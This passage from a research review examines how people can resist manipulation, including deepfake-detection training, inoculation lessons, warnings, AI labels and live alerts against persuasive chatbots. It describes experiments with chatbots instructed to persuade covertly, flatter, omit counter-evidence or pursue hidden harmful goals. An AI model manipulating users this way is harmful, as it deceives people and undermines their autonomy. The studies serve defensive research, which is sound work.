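Later work on faked faces is less encouraging about brief lessons. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed each of 280 people 20 faces, some real and some made by the image generator StyleGAN2. Three of four groups received some form of advice, but none did significantly better than the group without advice. Overall accuracy was 62%, and people were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

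In October 2026, Guo, Jia and colleagues reported a more careful attempt in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They examined 500 AI-generated faces from five image generators and 500 real photographs, and listed visible flaws, such as mismatched earrings, hair that merges into skin or a face too perfect to be a photograph. They then created two kinds of training. The general course covered all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Each specific course covered one generator in a one- to three-minute video and five questions. In both, the computer explained every answer.

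Each of the 524 participants received one kind of course and took tests on images from one generator. The table shows how accurately they judged single images before and after training.

| Source of the fakes | General course | Specific course |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
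| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The specific course did at least as well as the general one for all five generators, and clearly better for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. For the other three, the difference in improvement was too uncertain to rely on. The general course made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion's faces. It made them more likely to call real photographs fake with Stable Diffusion, StyleGAN3 and GPT-5. Some of the flaws it taught were common in one generator's images and rare or absent in another's, so people may have looked for faults that weren't there. The dispute over *Bad News* involves the same confusion between judgement and suspicion, which the broader lesson made worse here.

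Five months later, 342 of the participants took the tests again without further training. Accuracy did not fall reliably in any of the 20 comparisons. Part of the retest reused images from the earlier session, but people also did about as well on new ones from the same generator. Participants who dropped out may have been less interested or less able, so the result probably overstates slightly how well people kept the skill.

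Guo and colleagues tested participants only on fakes from generators that their course had covered. Someone trained on StyleGAN3's odd skin textures, for example, was not tested on GPT-5's polished portraits. The experiment therefore shows the value of closely matching training to the test, but it doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch. The general course's failures only hint at that effect. The hint matters here because caricatured propaganda differs in its habits from the most persuasive chatbots.

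Newer systems don't always produce subtler fakes. Before any training, people found faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5 easier to detect than those from the older StyleGAN2, because the newer systems' faces looked idealised. An exaggerated example of that look might be quite good training for spotting faces from those two generators, for as long as they keep producing it.

### Practice with headlines

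Text is closer to propaganda than faces are, and the best test of practice with text found no benefit. *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) tested inductive learning, the Southampton group's preferred method, on 282 Americans divided into four groups. Two groups sorted 42 real-world headlines, half of them true, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. One of these groups used a version with badges, a progress bar and a chatty narrator. A third group played *Bad News*, and the fourth did nothing. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines.

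All four groups scored nearly the same, with an area under the curve of 0.79 for the group that did nothing, 0.79 for plain sorting, 0.81 for the game-like version and 0.79 for *Bad News*. The data were about 38 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it had one.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suggest that the training was too short. Participants saw 21 headlines of each kind once, whereas laboratory studies of people learning to sort shapes use more examples and repeat them. The researchers also note that participants got worse at sorting during training, most likely because the last batch of headlines was harder. If so, participants happened to move from easier headlines to harder ones, and this did not help them. But nobody had arranged the headlines along a single scale of difficulty, as Lawrence's method requires, so this is only weak evidence against starting with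 easy cases.

The more basic problem may be that true and false headlines need not look different. Two of their examples are a false claim that Nancy Pelosi's son had been arrested for murder and a true one that Donald Trump gave a million dollars towards hurricane recovery in Texas. A reader might know which is true, or guess from its plausibility, but neither headline contains a telltale sign like the mismatched earring. The feedback exercise that Leder and colleagues added to *Bad News* was more successful. It also required people to name the technique in each headline, which may have given them something to look for in the next one.

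### What blatant examples do to the standard

Caricature might do worse than fail to transfer. After a series of absurd messages, a moderately dishonest one could seem reasonable by comparison.

The best-known evidence that people's standards shift in this way comes from Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. They showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to judge innocuous ones unethical. The effect persisted even when people were warned about it and paid to resist it. Whether people see something as a threat evidently depends partly on what else they have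 seen recently.

A caricatured lesson might cause the same process in reverse. People who have just seen a lot of blatant manipulation might come to count only blatant cases as manipulation. The lesson could also have the opposite effect later. If people leave it looking for manipulation and find little of the kind they practised on, they may start to see it in ordinary advocacy, as Levari's participants came to see purple dots as blue.

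Rarity does not always widen a category, however. In one version of their deepfake task, Josephs and colleagues made only 20% of the videos fake. Without caricatures, people caught 54.8% of the fakes, compared with 73.3% when half the videos were fake. They could tell real from fake about as well but wanted more obvious signs before calling a video fake. One difference is that these participants were told after every video whether they had been right, so they could learn that "real" was usually the right answer. Most people scrolling through a feed get no such feedback, so it is hard to know which result would apply to them.

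Neither experiment involved propaganda, and both needed long series of judgements to shift people's standards, so a single leaflet may be too brief to have the same effect. The nearest result in persuasion remains the sarcasm study that Compton and van der Linden describe, in which a warning about sarcastic messages left people more open to a message without sarcasm. It is a single study, but it tested what people would face after practising on caricatures, which is a persuasive message without the feature they had learned to watch for.

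### Refutations that miss the argument

McGuire found that refuting one set of objections gave no immediate protection against another, though it did after a week. *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) found narrower protection in an experiment with real propaganda themes. It tested inoculation against astroturfing, the use of fake accounts to make an opinion look popular. The researchers showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments of this kind on three issues, after some had read one of three inoculation messages. The comments shifted people's opinions and made them less certain of them. Only the message that refuted the same arguments the comments used gave any protection, and that protection was gone two weeks later. Refuting different arguments did not help even at first.

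This is strong evidence against preparing people for one message when they will face a different one. It is weaker evidence against teaching people about a manipulation technique, because the matched message rebutted particular arguments. Lessons about techniques carried over to new subjects in Lewandowsky and Yesilada's trial and in PERIL's. However, the material people saw after the lessons used the technique fairly openly, and the gains in PERIL's trial were in recognising the technique.

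When a chatbot makes dozens of claims in a conversation and chooses them to suit what the person has just written, a lesson cannot cover every argument. If protection depends on the lesson resembling the later manipulation, the lesson has to cover something the chatbot does repeatedly, such as presenting only the evidence for one side.

### From faces to arguments

Most of the evidence on training with fakes comes from images, and it applies poorly to arguments for reasons that affect both sides of the debate.

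Mismatched earrings and hair that runs into the skin are evidence that an image is fake. An alarming tone is much weaker evidence of deception, since a shopkeeper's furious complaint about her rent can be true. So although exaggerating the flaws in a video makes it easier to judge correctly, readers may reach the wrong verdict when the alarm in a text is exaggerated.

Some manipulation also works by omission, so its messages contain nothing to exaggerate. The chatbot arguing about Ferry Road can leave out the towns where trade improved, and close reading won't reveal this unless the reader knows or suspects that those towns exist. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues excluded headlines that were accurate but misleading, such as one reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, because readers could reasonably disagree about whether to call them fake. That was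 right for their experiment, but it means their training and test lacked the kind of message most like a skilled persuader's.

Feedback is also harder to give on arguments than on edited images. Every image on Deep Angel either had something erased from it or did not, so the site could show people at once whether they were right. One-sidedness is a matter of degree, so a learner may fairly dispute a teacher's judgement that an argument is manipulative.

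On the other hand, a refutation can state the rule for spotting manipulation, so the caricature only has to make that rule memorable. People learning to tell two blended faces apart have to find the difference by trial and error, and McLaren and Suret's participants found it hard to put into words. The image studies don't show how often people apply a stated rule to a message that looks nothing like the example. The Southampton sorting task doesn't show this either, because nobody in it learned a rule.

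### The comparison nobody seems to have run

Each of these experiments lacks something needed to answer the question. The easy-to-hard studies compared easy with hard practice, but they used faces and brightness. Fosco's team exaggerated existing fakes and never removed the exaggeration. Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of training, neither of which used exaggerated examples, and tested people on the same generator they had studied. Zerback and colleagues tested whether people resisted persuasion after reading refutations that did or did not match the later message, but didn't vary how blatant the examples were. No published trial appears to have trained some people on caricatured propaganda and others on realistic propaganda, then measured how much a persuasive model changed each group's views.

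Such a trial would need at least four groups, with lessons of equal length. One group would study caricatures, another realistic examples, and a third a series that moves from caricatures to subtle messages, with feedback at every step. The fourth would have a lesson on another topic. The three propaganda lessons should use the same refutation, word for word, so that any difference in results could be traced to the examples rather than the explanations. Afterwards, half of each group would talk with a chatbot that argues its side selectively, and half with one that argues for the same position fairly and gives the evidence against it.

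The rival explanations predict different results:

| If this is how the lesson works | Then people trained on caricatures should |
|---|---|
| Obvious cases teach a feature that subtle ones also have | Resist the selective chatbot better than the untrained group, with the graded series doing best |
| People learn only the cues they practised on | Do about as well as the untrained group, and worse than those trained on realistic examples |
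| Blatant examples raise the standard for what counts as manipulation | Move further towards the selective chatbot's view than the untrained group |
| The lesson mostly makes people suspicious | Resist the fair chatbot as much as the selective one |

The trial would have to be large, because the differences between lessons are probably small. Suppose the selective chatbot moves untrained people by ten points out of 100, and caricatures and realistic examples differ by two points in how much of that shift they prevent. If we assume that people's opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual sample-size formula gives about 16 × (25 ÷ 2)², or roughly 2,500 people for each combination of lesson and chatbot. Eight combinations would need about 20,000 people. That is more than any of the laboratory prebunking trials had, but about a quarter of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited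 for their 2025 experiments on how chatbots persuade.

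## What reduces the pull of a persuasive chatbot?

Researchers have already run part of that trial. In several experiments since late 2025, people talked with a persuasive chatbot after receiving a warning or a short lesson, or while software flagged the chatbot's tricks. None of these defences used caricature, so the experiments don't test whether caricature works. They show how much protection people can get without it, in one case from a paragraph of fewer than 60 words.

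### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

The simplest defence is an identity label, a notice that content or a conversation partner is AI. The European Union has required one for chatbots since August 2026. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on arguments written by GPT-4o. Each of 1,601 Americans read an argument for one of four policies on which few people hold firm views, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

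The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that by 0.11 points, with an uncertainty range of about −1.7 to 2.0. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI or human label believed it. Many must have learned something from it, because only 31% of readers without a label thought an AI had written their argument. The word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative, but the result gives little reason to expect labels on text to reduce persuasion much.

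Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether labelling a live chatbot as AI made it less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had moved opinion strongly in the 2025 British experiments and reused the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best there. One group saw no label, while another saw a card with an "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Adjusted for people's starting opinions, the difference was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than about two points in either direction.

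Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label. In the group that saw no label, 98% knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% falsely remembered seeing one. That explanation does not fit the earlier study, where most readers had not guessed that an AI wrote their argument. Gallegos and colleagues instead suggest that evidence-based arguments seem credible whoever writes them.

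AI labels affect how people rate a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they carried an AI label, and another in which they thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), people rated a chatbot as less persuasive after a disclosure halfway through the session, yet their attitudes kept shifting as before, so ratings alone can make labels look more protective than they are. The disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the ratings.

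Knowing that the speaker is an AI hasn't reliably protected people from political persuasion, but it can make the AI less persuasive in some settings. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment with 554 people in which a conversation with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought their partner was human.

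### Knowing what it is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same card and banner with an intent disclosure added, which is a notice of what a persuasive system is trying to make the user believe, and how. People read that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion without revealing its goal, and which position it would argue for. The card also quoted those instructions and explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinion. People had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. The chatbot had no information about which notice each person had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments accordingly.

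| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift, in points out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Aware of a persuasion attempt (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Argued back in their heads (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Thought the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Openly disagreed during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The intent disclosure cut the shift roughly in half on both the more and the less persuadable issues. People who saw it wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no notice, so it did not work by driving people away. About a fifth of those who saw it could not correctly recall it afterwards. The estimated reduction was about 8.6 points for people who took it in, compared with about 6.7 for everyone who saw it.

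A much more general notice also worked. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some people read a short paragraph about language models before talking to a chatbot. It explained that these models can sound confident while being wrong or unbalanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. It made no claim about the particular chatbot the reader was about to use.

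In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which argued either from facts or from emotion. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 contested questions, such as the minimum wage or gun background checks, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The model argued against the person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Across both studies, warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%). The general paragraph alone reduced it by 46%.

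"About half" is approximate. Warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4, which would make the reduction nearer a quarter. The two figures can differ this much because the size of the shift varied widely between studies and topics, and the pooled percentage gives most weight to the most precise comparisons. However, part of the 8.4-point shift was probably not persuasion. As with the early *Bad News* ratings, extreme answers tend to soften the second time people answer, and the model always argued in that direction. The warning cannot have prevented this softening, so its effect on real persuasion may have been larger than the percentages suggest.

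Orchinik and Rand also found that the warnings lowered trust in generative AI by 0.83 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from no change. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that warnings breed suspicion, but it is a weak test of whether people can tell manipulative chatbots from fair ones, because neither team included a chatbot that argued fairly. Someone who still trusts AI in general might have dismissed a balanced and accurate case for denser housing after reading the warning, and Orchinik and Rand call for research on that question.

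### Why knowing the purpose might help

Both teams draw on the idea of persuasion knowledge, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 1994. It means what people know about how and why others try to influence them. Someone who recognises a persuasion attempt can ask what the persuader wants, bear in mind that the persuader chose which claims to present, and look for objections. People have less reason to do this when they think they are simply getting information.

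Knowing a chatbot's instructions could help with manipulation by omission, which close reading cannot reveal. If the Marrowby resident knows that the chatbot has been told to oppose the Saturday closure, she has a reason to ask whether trade improved in any towns with similar closures, even though the chatbot never mentions them.

The answers in the table fit this account. People who saw the intent disclosure were more aware of the persuasion attempt and argued back more. They also rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but anger did not reliably rise and stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked these questions after measuring opinions, so the order of events is uncertain. People who had not changed their minds might have concluded afterwards that they had argued back.

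If persuasion knowledge is the mechanism, a notice should help only when it adds to what people already know. McGuire and Papageorgis found something similar in 1962, when forewarning helped only students who had not already met objections to their beliefs. In the British experiment, people who saw no notice scored 4.6 out of 7 for awareness, so many of them already had some idea of what the chatbot was doing. The notice told people outright what many would otherwise only have suspected.

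It is less clear whether people need to know which side the chatbot is on. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, some people read the general warning followed by a sentence naming the question at issue and the answer the model was instructed to promote. This specific warning reduced opinion change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. One explanation is that a chatbot's position becomes obvious within a message or two, so learning it earlier helps little. If so, the position named on Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card may also have contributed little, and most of the protection would have come from telling people that the chatbot was meant to change their minds.

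But the second study was too small to rule out that naming the direction helps. Its figures are compatible with a further reduction of about three points, which would be almost half the effect of the British disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the stated purpose, the position, the methods and the order to conceal as one package, and they do not claim to know which element mattered. The order to conceal could well have mattered, since a partner told to hide its goal is plainly not being open. However, the general American warning contained nothing like that and still worked, so a disclosure does not seem to need it.

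Both results may also arise because people who have just read that a chatbot might manipulate them stick to their first answer to avoid looking gullible, even if they have changed their minds. Orchinik and Rand could partly check this in their housing study, because one of its five outcomes was a choice about which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. But they averaged that choice with the four opinion questions, so their main result does not show whether the warning changed what people did with money.

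### Distrusting AI in general

The American warning combined two messages, that AI makes mistakes and that someone may be using it to persuade. Evidence on the first message alone is less encouraging. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most participants read a ChatGPT-written article promoting trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Before the article, some read a passage about how AI systems absorb human biases and make false claims.

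In the first experiment, the passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but had almost no effect on how much they relied on the article when answering questions about economics. Placing ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", after the article did not reduce their reliance either. People relied on the article about as much when it carried a human byline.

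For the second experiment, the team wrote a longer passage that also covered invented experts and statistics, and malicious people who use AI to pursue a hidden agenda. The new article contained such inventions, including a nonexistent professor. Reliance on the article fell by 0.25 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant with about 100 people in each group. The intent disclosure in the British experiment had an effect of the same size, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could detect it because their groups were about five times as large. Spearing and colleagues may therefore have missed a real but modest benefit, although their first experiment found hardly any sign of one.

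Correcting the article afterwards reduced reliance on it by 0.36 standard deviations. People who read both the passage and the correction did not differ significantly from people who had never seen the misleading article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had learned to be sceptical still did not know enough economics to find the flaws, and that the correction gave them that knowledge. Yet the warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments worked without giving any facts about housing or the minimum wage. The difference might be that a sceptical person can question a chatbot but not an article. Nobody has tested the same warning in both settings.

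*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* reports a follow-up with 400 people and a misleading AI-written article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others also did an educational activity. Both approaches reduced trust in AI-generated information and the article's influence on beliefs. Adding the activity reduced them more, but neither approach removed the article's influence entirely. Unlike in the economics experiments, the explanation worked without the activity, so the topic or the exact wording probably matters a lot.

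### Playing the part of the model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of active inoculation against a persuasive chatbot. Its online tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has the player act as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a sentence, copies the style of example answers, and picks the better of two acceptable replies. An on-screen score gets worse after each bad choice. As in *Bad News*, players learn about persuasion partly by producing it. They produce messages urging someone to lose weight, using appeals to credibility and logic, and see how models use emotion and personal details.

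Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three GPT-4o agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped to book a hotel while promoting certain options. No real money changed hands. The tutorial lowered the odds that the agent would succeed by 42%. For example, if agents had persuaded half of the people who watched the video, they would have persuaded about 37% of those who took the tutorial. The uncertainty range runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large.

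The tutorial made people harder to persuade in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance. They also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial influenced who refused, so the differences may reflect who agreed to pay in each group.

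It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's ratings of their own AI knowledge, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The team did not test the persuasion exercises separately from the rest of the tutorial, and the comparison group watched a video, which is much less engaging. The result therefore does not show that producing persuasion was what helped.

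### Warnings during the conversation

A warning can also arrive while the chatbot is talking. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative habit. It looks for five:

- flattery
- favouring one brand
- claims to human memories or feelings
- slipping in topics the user never raised
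- encouraging something harmful

In the experiment, 150 Americans used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was scripted to use these habits at set points, and each time people then decided whether to follow its suggestion. In one case, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. People could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

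| Help received | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on the five habits beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alerts reliably reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Of the people with these alerts, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help. This is some evidence for warning people at the moment they need it, but it does not establish that alerts work better than prebunking. The effect of the briefings fell just short of statistical significance, and with 30 people in each group, the gap of about six points between a briefing and the dismissable alerts could easily be chance. Having people write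 their own manipulative message added nothing noticeable to the briefing, and making them answer each alert seemed, if anything, to make the alerts less effective.

The dismissable alerts made people less likely to follow bad suggestions, but no more likely to flag manipulative messages or to report afterwards that manipulation had been present. Many prebunking trials have found the opposite, an improvement in recognition without one in resistance. Four in five participants flagged no manipulative messages. Flattery was the most effective tactic. People followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages.

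The alerts were often inaccurate. On average, people with dismissable alerts would have seen about 13 of them over 28 replies, including about four where the script contained no manipulation, so some of the benefit may have come from general wariness. The main result covers only the suggestions that came with a manipulative habit, so it does not show whether people also turned down good ones.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found a much bigger effect. In it, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone with a question about money towards high-risk decisions. After the agent's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they saw small tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted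 the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, an explanation and the hidden goal it might serve.

The beliefs of people who didn't see these disclosures moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's goal, while those of people who did moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The disclosures worked even though the agent had already made its case in three replies. People who saw them challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and disputed its claims in 28%. Those who went along with the agent more often also tended to move further towards its goal, but this is only a correlation.

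The DISARM interface showed people a warning and an explanation of the agent's purpose along with the tags. No group received the warning and explanation alone, so a one-sentence notice might have achieved much of the effect. The tags also displayed the tactic the agent had chosen before each reply, information a real tool would lack. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more often than chance. Without access to a chatbot's choice of tactic, a tool may be unable to reliably identify which sentence is manipulative.

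### What a caricature has to beat

These results suggest that a general warning, which takes well under a minute to read and needs no example of propaganda, removes somewhere between a quarter and a half of a chatbot's effect on opinion. A caricatured dose already includes such a warning. If people who had seen one resisted a chatbot better than people who had no lesson, the warning alone could explain the difference. A trial of caricature therefore needs another group that reads only the warning, to show whether the caricature adds anything.

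A caricature could add something, because people who saw the British intent disclosure still moved by 6.3 points. The disclosure mentions one-sided information in the abstract, and a caricature could make it concrete. However, it would have to exaggerate a trick that a capable persuader would use. Instead of a shouting leaflet about the cycling club, people in Marrowby might read an absurd exchange in which a resident asks a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of the Saturday closure. The chatbot replies with 40 statistics against it, and when she asks for a single argument in favour, it offers 40 more against it.

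The experiments also give a reason to doubt that this would help. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of their agent on 12 people, many of whom spotted its heavy-handed manipulation on their own. They then saw less reason to look at the explanations, so the team made the agent subtler for the main experiment. People shown a caricature might likewise see less reason to pay attention to the lesson that comes with it.

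Detecting any benefit from a caricature beyond that of a warning would take a large trial. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr adjusted for people's starting opinions, the remaining spread in people's answers was about 19 points, somewhat less than the 25 assumed in the earlier calculation. If a caricature removed two points more than the warning did, the same formula gives about 1,500 people per group, roughly three times as many as they had.

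## How long does the protection last?

The short warnings that made chatbots less persuasive came just before the conversation. The effect of a lesson built on caricatured propaganda has to last longer, because people may see the lesson months before they encounter real propaganda. By then they may have forgotten it, or remember only that it was funny.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, a 2025 paper by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, provides the most thorough evidence on how the protection fades. It reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans, using lessons in the form of a text, a game or a video. The team tested people immediately, after about ten days or after about a month. Some people also had a booster, a reminder or repeat of the lesson, at around day ten. In most of the experiments, people who had the lesson took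 the test only once, so practice could not improve their scores.

### A text, a game and a video

In the first experiment, 1,825 people were taught that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and were warned about a misleading petition that suggests otherwise. Everyone read the petition just before estimating what share of climate scientists agree (the correct answer is 97%). Among people who had no lesson, the average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5%. Among people who read the petition straight after the lesson, it rose from 84.7% to 92.1%. Because their estimates rose, the lesson taught them a fact as well as countering the petition, so part of the lasting effect may be people remembering the number.

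The second experiment used *Bad News* with 674 people, who rated the reliability of social media posts. Its booster was a new five-minute version of the game. The other three experiments used the emotional language video from the YouTube campaign and asked people to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. In the third, a 30-second cut worked as well as the full video, which lasts 1 minute 48 seconds. The fourth followed 4,821 people for up to a month. The fifth tested three different boosters on 2,220 people.

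The table gives the difference between people who had the lesson and people who did not, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Lesson | Straight away | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24* | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
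| Short video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The game's protection faded quickly, but the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect. Nearly half the participants had dropped out by the last test, which left about 135 people in each group instead of the planned 220.

The video results seem to conflict. According to the paper's discussion, video effects stopped being significant within two weeks unless people had a booster, but in the fifth experiment the effect was still there after 29 days. This is probably because the fifth experiment tested everyone straight after the video as well as at the end, and the team counts that first test as a kind of booster. Dropout may also have contributed, since 60% of those who started the fifth experiment did not finish it, and people who stay in a month-long study are probably less forgetful than those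 who leave.

### Working out the rate of loss

If protection faded at a constant rate, it would have a half-life, the time it takes to lose half its strength. Two measurements are enough to calculate one:

half-life = days between the tests × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier effect ÷ later effect)

Over the first eight days of the text experiment, the half-life was 8 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.739 ÷ 0.384), or about 8 days. Over the next 21 days it was 21 × 0.693 ÷ ln(0.384 ÷ 0.281), or about 47 days. Neither figure fits the whole month. A constant half-life of 8 days would have left an effect of about 0.07 on day 29 instead of 0.28, and one of 47 days would have left about 0.66 on day 8 instead of 0.38.

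The protection seems to drop steeply at first and then level off, as memories generally do. But the measurements are imprecise, with uncertainty ranges of 0.21 to 0.56 on day 8 and 0.09 to 0.47 on day 29. A curve that starts at 0.70 and halves every 16 days would stay inside the range at all three tests, so a constant rate of decay remains possible.

The two decay curves lead to very different booster schedules. Suppose a campaign wants to keep at least half of the original effect for six months. If protection halves every 16 days and a booster restores it without slowing later decay, the campaign needs a booster every 16 days, or about 11 in total. If protection drops steeply and then levels off, the first booster should come after about a week. Later boosters could be further apart if each one also slows forgetting, as repetition tends to do in memory research.

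The text experiment offers a weak hint that repeating the lesson slows forgetting. People who read the lesson again on day 8 took the test 21 days later. If forgetting had started over at the same pace after the repeat, the effect should have been about 0.32, the value on the steep-then-level curve 21 days after a first lesson. The effect was 0.48, but the range around that figure, 0.29 to 0.66, includes 0.32, and the difference between one lesson and two was not statistically significant.

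No group in these experiments had more than one booster. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, the team predicts that more than five boosters would make the effects last many months, but this is an extrapolation from its theory of memory. One anonymous reviewer objected that an effect this small after a month does not deserve comparison with vaccination, and suggested plainer names such as "providing information" or "gaming". The team kept the word "inoculation" because it describes the procedure rather than the outcome, but added a statement that the protection is weaker than a vaccine's and wears off faster.

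Maertens and colleagues found that protection faded fastest at the start, whereas McGuire's work might suggest that it should grow during the first days, because his students resisted new objections only after a delay. The text experiment does not really contradict McGuire, because it tested people with the same petition that the lesson had warned about, and his students also resisted familiar objections at once. The game and the video are harder to reconcile with his account, because they helped people with unfamiliar posts straight away.

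### Memory or motivation

The team tested three explanations of why protection lasts. In the motivation model, which follows McGuire, a lesson makes people feel vulnerable, and they stay resistant for as long as they want to defend themselves. In the memory model, they stay resistant for as long as they remember what the lesson taught. In the combined model, people who care more about resisting manipulation learn the lesson better, and their memory of it then protects them.

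To compare the models, the team measured motivation with three statements, including one about whether thinking about misinformation made people want to defend their attitudes. It measured memory with a 12-question quiz on the lesson. Memory was the best predictor of resistance overall. In the game experiment, motivation had no reliable direct effect on resistance, but more motivated players remembered more, which fits the combined model.

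Memory explains lasting effects better than motivation does. A month after the text or the game, people who had taken the lesson remembered more of it than people who hadn't could guess, but they were no more motivated to resist misinformation, so motivation cannot explain any added resistance that remained. Even someone determined not to be fooled may also not know what to look for.

Much of the evidence that memory sustains the protection is only correlational. Attentive people probably remember more of a lesson and also judge posts more carefully, whether or not remembering the lesson helps them judge. The boosters are a better test because the team assigned them at random, but their results are mixed. Playing the short version of *Bad News* improved people's memory of the original game by 0.54 standard deviations compared with playing only once, but did not reliably restore their resistance.

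The fifth experiment was meant to separate the two explanations by giving people different second videos on about day nine.

| Second video | Effect on day 29 | Gain in quiz score over no booster |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video (no booster) | 0.23 | |
| Emotional music and warnings, no explanation | 0.26 | 0.10* |
| Explanation, no warnings | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| The original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |

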